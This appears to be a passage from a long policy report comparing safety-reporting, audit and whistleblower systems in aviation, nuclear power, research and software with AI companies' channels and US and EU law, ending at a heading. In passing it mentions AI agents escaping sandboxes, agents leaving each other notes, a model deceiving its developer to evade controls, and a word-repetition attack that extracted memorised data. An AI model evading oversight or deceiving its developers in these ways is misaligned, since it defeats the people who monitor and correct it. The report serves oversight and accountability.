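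Pilots who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) put their name and contact details on a strip of the report form. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each report within five working days, and that an analyst may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot as proof of having reported, deletes anything else that could identify someone, and destroys the original report. In the public database, the airport's name is often replaced with "ZZZ". This procedure avoids much of the usual trade-off between confidential and anonymous reports, because analysts can ask the pilot questions, but NASA keeps no name that could later leak.

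Pilots also get limited protection from penalties. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these are true:

- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
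- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

NASA doesn't show the FAA the reports that pilots file with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). If the FAA learns of a mistake some other way, the pilot can produce the stamped strip as proof of having reported it. NASA sends reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so the system doesn't protect people who did something seriously wrong. People also file reports when they have no penalty to avoid. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, told AOPA that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with broken rules.

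NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA, 2026). In February it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and sent 36 alerts about hazards to those who could fix them. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA also credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

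NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but it can't order anyone to fix anything, and it doesn't verify the reports. NASA acknowledges in *ASRS* that the reports aren't a representative sample of what goes wrong. Nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

Reports do little good when nobody acts on them, as a recent disaster shows. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to the accident investigators' review of safety data, presented in Price's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), people had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport, across several systems including ASRS. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*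 (2026) found that the FAA hadn't analysed the available data sufficiently or acted on warnings from local air traffic controllers.

Tracking data also showed far more close encounters between planes and helicopters than people had reported. They came within 500 feet of each other an average of 5.6 times a month. The tracked and reported counts aren't strictly comparable, because the industry had no standard definition of a close encounter, but people probably reported only a fraction of them. An AI company that receives three reports of agents escaping their sandboxes should therefore search its logs for others.

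### The nuclear plant where staff stopped speaking up

Staff at American nuclear plants report most faulty equipment and procedures through a tracking system called a corrective action programme. People who don't want to go through their managers can use a separate employee concerns programme. A senior executive at Dominion Energy said in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) that every nuclear plant has one. Workers can also go directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

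A concerns programme achieves little if people are afraid to use it. The NRC therefore wants plants to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the regulator without fear of retaliation. *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) sets out this expectation for all NRC licensees and their contractors. NRC regulations prohibit retaliation but don't require such an environment.

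The guidance suggests that senior managers review a proposed dismissal or demotion before it happens. They would ask whether the person had raised a concern, whether the company knew about it, and whether the supervisor seemed to be rushing unnecessarily. AI companies could easily adopt this practice. OpenAI follows up on retaliation only after a case has closed, when a manager may already have punished the person who reported.

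The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had a programme for employees to raise concerns, but it didn't work. From 1991, the company's own studies repeatedly found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns, but it never properly carried out the studies' recommendations. Staff took an average of 42 allegations a year to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead. One engineer, George Galatis, had objected since 1992 to the way the plant moved hot fuel into its storage pool, and in March 1996 Time magazine put his story on its cover.

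The NRC had known about Millstone's problems for years. It had confirmed many of the employees' complaints and penalised the company, but little had changed. By autumn 1996, all three reactors were shut down. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) barred the company from restarting any of them until it had a plan for handling concerns and an independent overseer that the NRC had approved. The overseer could go anywhere on the site and investigate complaints of harassment. It had to send its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so the company couldn't soften them first.

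The NRC also imposed a $2.1 million fine, a record at the time, but the shutdown cost far more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reports that repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner.

An unusual term in its contract barred the overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, from working for the owner for 12 months after the order ended, so it had no reason to write flattering reports in the hope of more business. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (Travers, 1999) reports that during the recovery the company enlarged its concerns team, trained managers and surveyed staff, most of whom eventually said they were willing to raise concerns. One reactor restarted in July 1998. Six months later, NRC staff recommended ending the oversight, although they still saw "some fragility" in the new arrangements.

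The NRC's staff also had no objection to the owner dropping the 12-month ban and hiring Little Harbor again. They had found the firm suitably critical, and some local people wanted it to stay. But a ban is a weaker safeguard if the owner can drop it when the overseer does well, because the next overseer will know that the owner could hire it again.

Anthropic or OpenAI could hire an overseer for its reporting channel on Little Harbor's original terms and have it report to an outside body as well as the company. But the company could end the arrangement when the oversight became uncomfortable, which Millstone's owner could not do if it wanted to sell electricity.

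### When a university investigates its own scientist

Research misconduct is a useful comparison because universities, like AI companies, usually investigate their own staff. The US Public Health Service, which funds much American biomedical research, revised its misconduct rules in 2024, and universities have had to follow them since January 2026. The rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest mistakes and differences of opinion. To find someone guilty, the university must show that they probably did it, that they acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that it was a significant departure from accepted practice in their field.

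Suppose a technician reports that a professor invented some measurements.

1. **Assessment:** A university officer decides whether the allegation, if true, would be misconduct and is specific enough to check.
2. **Inquiry:** The university secures the notebooks and data no later than when it tells the professor. It then has 90 days, in most cases, to decide whether the allegation may have substance.
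3. **Investigation:** This must start within 30 days of that decision and normally finish within 180 days. The university interviews people, records what they tell it, and lets the professor respond to a draft report before a senior official decides.
4. **Outside oversight:** The Office of Research Integrity, part of the federal health department, hears about the case when the university decides to investigate. It later reviews the university's record and can make its own findings. The government can bar the professor from federal funding, and the professor can appeal.

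The rules make the university exclude people who have unresolved conflicts of interest with anyone in the case, but the university itself may lose grants and a star scientist if the technician is right. The federal office mostly works from the record the university compiled. If the university drops the allegation after the inquiry, it must keep its reasons on file, but it doesn't routinely have to send them to the office. Anthropic's promise to tell its board about all reports, substantiated or not, is better in this respect, though its board isn't an outside body.

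Duke University's handling of a dispute over cancer research shows how this conflict can affect even an outside review. Anil Potti and his colleagues claimed that patterns of gene activity could show which chemotherapy would suit a patient. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at another institution, found serious errors in the work. In late 2009, Duke stopped enrolling patients in three trials based on it and asked outside experts for a review. Baggerly sent Duke a new critique, but the university didn't pass it on to the reviewers, who supported the research. The trials resumed in early 2010.

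Duke suspended the trials again that summer, after The Cancer Letter, a trade publication, reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. The Office of Research Integrity found in 2015 that he had committed misconduct. The 2009 reviewers weren't conducting a formal misconduct investigation, but they had the same problem as an AI auditor who sees only the documents the company selects. If Baggerly had been able to write to them directly, patients might not have joined the trials in 2010.

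AI companies could copy the early seizure of evidence, the deadlines and the automatic notice to an outside body. The definition of misconduct would cover an employee who faked a safety test, but not one who honestly ran a flawed test or launched a dangerous model after following every rule.

### Flaws that outsiders find

In software security, the person who reports a problem often has no connection to the company. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Reporting privately protects users by keeping the flaw from attackers at first, and the deadline protects them by preventing the maker from keeping it secret indefinitely. If a flaw affects many products, a body such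 as the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh can help contact all the makers.

Researchers also need legal protection, because testing a system's defences can look like breaking into it. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research within stated limits. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law.

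Coordinated disclosure has already worked for AI. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever sometimes made it produce text memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing in November.

In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed making flaw reporting routine for AI systems. Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. Companies would accept reports about many kinds of harm, not just conventional security flaws, and offer researchers a safe harbour. A shared centre would pass reports on to other developers, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

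The safe harbour matters because AI companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which researchers have to do to test them. A company could sue the researchers or close their accounts. In an earlier proposal from 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked for protection against account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Companies could still act against someone who stole users' data or published dangerous details early. But one company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

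AI flaws are also harder to confirm than most software bugs, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a prompt produces dangerous instructions once in every 100 attempts. An employee who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

The employee might reject a correct report or believe that a failed fix has worked, so researchers should report how many times they tried a prompt and how many times it succeeded. Even a fix that works may block only one wording of the prompt, and a developer can't repair copies of an open model that people have downloaded. Outsiders also can't test models they have no access to, so this kind of disclosure would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes in May 2026.

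### Complaints from people outside the company

Many people affected by AI are neither staff nor researchers. They include users, the data workers who label text and images for training, and people who live near data centres. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, expect companies to provide or take part in grievance mechanisms for people they may harm. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective mechanism. The AI examples in the table are illustrative.

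| Criterion | What it means | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it is for trust it, and someone is accountable for its fairness | A data worker's complaint about a contractor doesn't go to that contractor's managers |
| Accessible | People know about it and get help with obstacles such as language or fear | A worker in Nairobi can complain in Swahili, without a company account |
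| Predictable | The steps, likely timing and possible outcomes are clear | A user whose account was closed knows when a person will review the decision |
| Equitable | Complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need | Residents receive a data centre's emissions figures and can consult an independent engineer |
| Transparent | The parties hear about progress, and the public can see how well the mechanism performs | The company publishes how many complaints it received, how long they took and what it changed |
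| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies respect internationally recognised human rights | A settlement doesn't stop a worker from joining a union |
| A source of continuous learning | The company uses complaints to prevent further harm | Several complaints about answers on self-harm lead to new tests of the model |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Affected people help to design it, and the parties look for an agreed solution | Users, data workers and residents comment on the procedure before it opens |

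A chatbot's thumbs-down button is easy to find, but it fails most of these criteria. A parent whose child received dangerous advice needs a reply from someone with the authority to act. A company with very many users can't investigate every complaint by hand, so it could use software to group similar complaints and have staff read the most serious.

Data workers often find it harder to report concerns, because the AI company isn't their employer. In January 2023, Time reported that Kenyan workers at Sama, an outsourcing firm, had taken home less than $2 an hour for labelling graphic descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI's rule is that outside firms' workers should usually go to their own employer first. This fails the first criterion if the complaint is about that employer, or about conditions that follow from its contract with OpenAI. The AI company should accept such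 complaints directly and require its suppliers not to punish the people who make them, as the NRC expects of nuclear companies and their contractors.

People living near data centres may never have used the company's products. In Memphis, residents objected to the gas turbines that powered xAI's data centre, and the county health department decided on the permits. A company complaints office could answer questions about noise and pollution before they led to a legal dispute, but it couldn't replace the health department.

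According to the commentary on Principle 31, a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. If the two sides can't agree, an independent third party should decide. AI companies' staff channels would be better if they followed the same rule. The commentary also warns that a badly designed mechanism can worsen people's sense of grievance.

### What AI companies could copy

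The FAA can offer pilots leniency in exchange for reports because it has the power to punish them. An AI company has the same power over its staff, so it could promise not to discipline a researcher who accidentally gives an agent the wrong permissions and reports it within 10 days. But it couldn't promise that a regulator or a court would be equally lenient.

Removing identities from reports, as NASA does, works better when many people could have written them. A report about a misread instruction at an unnamed airport could come from any of thousands of pilots, but on a small AI safety team, colleagues could still guess who had reported a problem. A system that covered every frontier developer could hide reporters' identities somewhat better, especially if it waited a few months and combined similar reports before publishing them. Urgent warnings would still have to go out immediately.

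Such a system would also need an agreed definition of an incident. Developers could start with events that are fairly easy to recognise, such as an agent accessing a system without permission, staff using a model before a required test, or a monitor being off while agents were running. An employee's concern that a new model is becoming more deceptive may be more important, but it would be hard to capture on a form, so the employee needs to discuss it with experts who can examine the model.

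A shared system is worth having even if it covers only the simpler cases. NASA warns that when companies keep reports to themselves, they may suppress information that makes them look bad, and the rest of the industry can't learn from them. If a neutral body had passed on what OpenAI's staff saw on the package server in May 2026, without naming OpenAI, other developers whose agents install software in a similar way could have checked their own servers that week. Such a body wouldn't need to be large. ASRS received 94,302 reports in 2017, and in 2018 it had a staff of 28, some of them part-time.

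## What does the law require?

As of December 5, 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a company to commission an independent audit because it builds frontier AI models. Illinois will require one every year starting in 2028. Some laws on reporting concerns, however, are already in force. California requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

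| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Independent audit? | Reports by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No, but companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Anonymous channel at large developers; protects some employees |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | No | Protects employees who report violations of law |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | No, but the European Commission can send in experts | EU Whistleblower Directive applies |
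| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Outside tests of models, with exceptions | Encourages companies to protect and inform staff |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | No, same disclosure as California | Nothing of its own; general state law applies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Yes, every year | Confidential channel and protections from 2027 |
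| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; auditor registry due by 2029 | Sets rules for auditors | Nothing |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in Congress | No | Would protect employees and contractors nationwide |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator | Nothing |

### Disclosure in California and New York

Most duties in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) apply to "large frontier developers". The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

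Such a company must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that involved no third-party evaluators could apparently meet this last requirement by saying so.

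These summaries are due only when a model becomes available to someone outside the company. For models that staff use internally, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring the case. The law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so the penalty is small for them, but a public finding that a company lied might cost it more.

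SB 53 also has a sensible rule on redactions. A company that redacts a document it has to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. The rule covers only the company's own documents, so it doesn't help readers of METR's reports.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in at Hugging Face because it didn't meet the law's definition of such an incident. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk.

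New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will add little on audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, signed in March, as closely tracking SB 53. The required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to SB 53's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, though New York will also have an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

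According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, New York's original bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors to verify their compliance, and would have protected whistleblowers. Lawmakers removed both provisions. California's policy working group had also recommended third-party audits, but SB 53 left them out.

### The first audit mandate

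Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

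The developers concerned also operate in Illinois, so the law could in practice bring audits to the whole American industry. But if auditors check only for compliance, a developer could prepare for 2028 by writing a thinner framework, as Gallagher says Anthropic did when California's law approached.

California passed two laws on AI auditors that September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

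The California laws reported in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* set standards for audits and the people who do them. They don't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, though the headline could be read that way. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers of the largest models to commission yearly audits.

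The registry could still affect voluntary work. An evaluator who checks whether Anthropic follows its framework is arguably checking compliance with SB 53 and might need to register. One who studies whether Anthropic's agents could escape control probably wouldn't. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because it feared California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

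Congress could also override much of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

### Outside evaluation in Europe

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. They may do all the testing themselves. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules began.

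The Commission can also evaluate a company's model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents don't settle whether it has complied or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The company must then provide access. No American state has given its regulators this power over AI developers. This is closer to a bank examination than METR's arrangement with Anthropic is, because the regulator chooses the examiner.

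Outside testing is more routine under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, as well as testing the model itself. The code allows two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through an adequate assessment.
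- The company looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

A company that relies on an exception has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. This rule is better than California's because a company has to explain why it had no outside evaluation, not just disclose that it had none. However, an evaluator can meet the code's terms by testing the model, without auditing the company. Signatories give the AI Office their full reports and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

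Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can propose its own way of showing that it does.

### A "morally binding" promise

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

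*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor their models during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

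On paper, this structure is good because it covers training as well as release and gives the auditor someone to report to besides the executives. But "evaluator" could mean someone who does much narrower work than an audit, and none of the four layers gives staff a channel for reporting concerns.

The accord creates no legal duties, so no regulator can fine a signatory for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that even Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord mentions that its measures could later become law.

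The pledges had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that followed. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have the board committee meet.

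Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that starts work the following summer. The published commitments also don't specify what the auditor may see, who pays, or whether the findings will be public. Anthropic and OpenAI can presumably point to their existing evaluators.

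California's SB 53 might make one part of the pledge enforceable. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a signatory falsely announced that an auditor had checked its catastrophic-risk controls, the state's attorney general might have a case. A company that openly abandoned the pledge would not violate this rule by doing so.

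### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to give "covered employees" a way to report anonymously inside the company. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. The engineer who couldn't find the hacking test might not, because she maintains the software that gives staff access to models. A court would have to decide whether that work counts as managing the risk. A recruiter who overhears something alarming isn't covered, and neither is a contractor.

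The employee can report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, including a breach of the company's own framework. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets a high bar for catastrophe: the model must be at risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

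- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to crimes such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

An employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information shows such a danger or violation to use the channel. The company must then update the employee every month on the investigation and its response. To update people who report anonymously, the company needs a two-way line like OpenAI's.

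At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. OpenAI's published policy contains no commitment to regular board updates, but the law requires them for reports of this kind.

SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, doesn't require an independent investigator, and doesn't stop a manager from trying to guess who sent an anonymous report. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still counts the secure channel and the duty to tell employees their rights as a step forward.

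A separate part of the law forbids retaliation and also applies to smaller frontier developers. It protects covered employees who report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. But they need "reasonable cause" to believe what they report, which is a stricter test than good faith. An employee with a sincere but poorly founded concern may therefore have the right to use the channel but no protection from retaliation.

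An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. The employee can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up.

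The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or independent auditors. An employee who tells METR about a missing test therefore can't rely on this part of SB 53, even if METR is in the best position to check. If lawmakers want audits and reports to support each other, they should add independent auditors to the list.

### Older protections, and Europe's

California's Labor Code section 1102.5 protects a much broader group: employees in any industry who tell a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 leaves these rights intact and has indirectly extended them, because large developers now break the law if they violate their own frameworks. Any employee who reports such a violation should therefore be protected. That includes the engineer, whatever her job description, if the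 framework requires the hacking test. This protection, like the scope of Anthropic's own channel, shrinks when the company drops a promise.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers far more people. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people who work for a company's subcontractors and suppliers. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also go straight to the authorities. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or when the person reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. If an employer treats someone worse after they report, the employer has to prove that it had another reason.

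The AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model's developer. They can write anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can reply with questions and updates. The directive did not specifically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act until August 2, 2026, eight months after the tool opened. Each country applies that protection through its own law. A researcher in San Francisco can also use the tool, but European law probably couldn't protect her from being fired.

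### Reporting a danger that breaks no rule

Suppose a developer lets thousands of agents work overnight unmonitored because monitoring uses expensive computing power. Its framework doesn't promise to monitor them, and no specific rule requires it to. An employee tells her manager that the agents could carry out a devastating cyberattack. The manager moves her to a worse job.

In California, her protection depends on her job. If she works on the safety team, SB 53 protects her as long as she had reasonable cause to expect harm on the law's catastrophic scale. A fear that the agents would break into another company and steal some passwords wouldn't be enough. If she designs the company's billing system, SB 53 doesn't protect her, even if she knows as much about the agents as her colleague on the safety team. Section 1102.5 doesn't help either, because she hasn't reported a violation.

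New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, would treat the two employees alike. It protects anyone, including individual contractors, who reasonably believes that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. Before going to a public body, they must usually try to tell the employer. Because section 740 offers this protection, workers lost less than it seems when lawmakers removed the whistleblower provisions from the RAISE Act.

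Since 2025, Illinois's general law has protected employees who report such dangers, though not genuine independent contractors. The state's new AI law will add confidential reporting channels and protections for employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. British law, which matters to Google DeepMind's staff in London, also protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, if they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest.

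In the EU, the practice might be unlawful, because the AI Act imposes a general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without plainly breaking them. An employee in Paris would have a decent argument on either ground, but she couldn't be sure of winning until courts have decided some cases.

| Where she works | Safety researcher | Billing engineer | Independent contractor |
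|---|---|---|---|
| California | Protected if the danger is catastrophic | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| New York | Protected | Protected | Protected if working as an individual |
| Illinois | Protected | Protected | Probably not protected |
| European Union | Protected if the practice breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose | Same | Same |
| Anywhere in the US, if the federal bill passes | Protected | Protected | Protected |

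Contractors have the least protection in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks. An employee of an outsourcing firm may have rights against that firm, but these don't help much if the AI company asks the firm to send someone else. The laws in the table probably wouldn't help a data worker in Nairobi who notices a dangerous model.

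The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove most of these differences within the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The last category would cover the unmonitored agents, even if they were unlikely to cause more than 50 casualties.

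Under the bill, people could report to their employer, a federal regulator or Congress. Anyone punished for reporting would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department took more than 180 days. A court could order the company to give them their job back and pay double their lost wages. Companies couldn't make staff sign these rights away or force them into private arbitration. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

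## What happened when AI company staff raised concerns?

In spring 2024, when departing OpenAI staff first made headlines by raising concerns, California had no whistleblower law written for AI. The more immediate obstacle to speaking up was a contract OpenAI asked people to sign when they left.

That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the contract barred former employees from ever criticising the company or revealing that the contract existed. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

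Sam Altman didn't dispute the terms. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Altman said staff had already been fixing the papers for about a month. Perhaps they would have finished without Vox's reporting, but former employees didn't learn they were free to talk until after the story came out.

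Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for long-term AI safety, left the company in the same week. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI for putting too little effort into security, monitoring and safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI's leaders replied that they accepted that meeting their safety standard might delay releases. They disbanded the team and said its work would continue elsewhere in the company.

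### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 people, most of them current or former OpenAI staff, signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn" the public. Six signed anonymously. According to The Verge, they wanted companies not to use contracts that forbid criticism, to provide a "verifiably" anonymous way to report problems, to let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, and not to retaliate. The ban on retaliation would protect people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. This was the most ambitious demand, because the employee would presumably decide when the other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate and already had an anonymous reporting line.

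In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. Transformer reports that OpenAI said it had never tried to stop anyone from going to a regulator. Both sides agree that the agreements banned criticism, but they dispute whether the agreements also blocked reports to regulators.

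OpenAI made two more changes that autumn. In September, Altman left the Safety and Security Committee, which until then had only made recommendations. The committee became an independent board body with the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns (Fortune, 2024). In October, OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns. Both followed months of public criticism, which was probably one reason for them, though OpenAI may have had others.

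### A document shared with outsiders

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. By his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz retells in *OpenAI #8*, he sent the board a memo about weak security after a serious incident, and OpenAI reprimanded him and then looked for a reason to dismiss him. The official reason was a leak. Aschenbrenner said the leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, that it contained nothing confidential, and that colleagues shared such documents all the time. He also said the company told him explicitly that he would have kept his job if he hadn't written the memo.

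OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns hadn't led to his departure. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the document and the company's records of how it had treated other people who shared similar documents. If OpenAI had tolerated such sharing until someone embarrassed management, the leak was probably a pretext.

### The dismissals of October 2026

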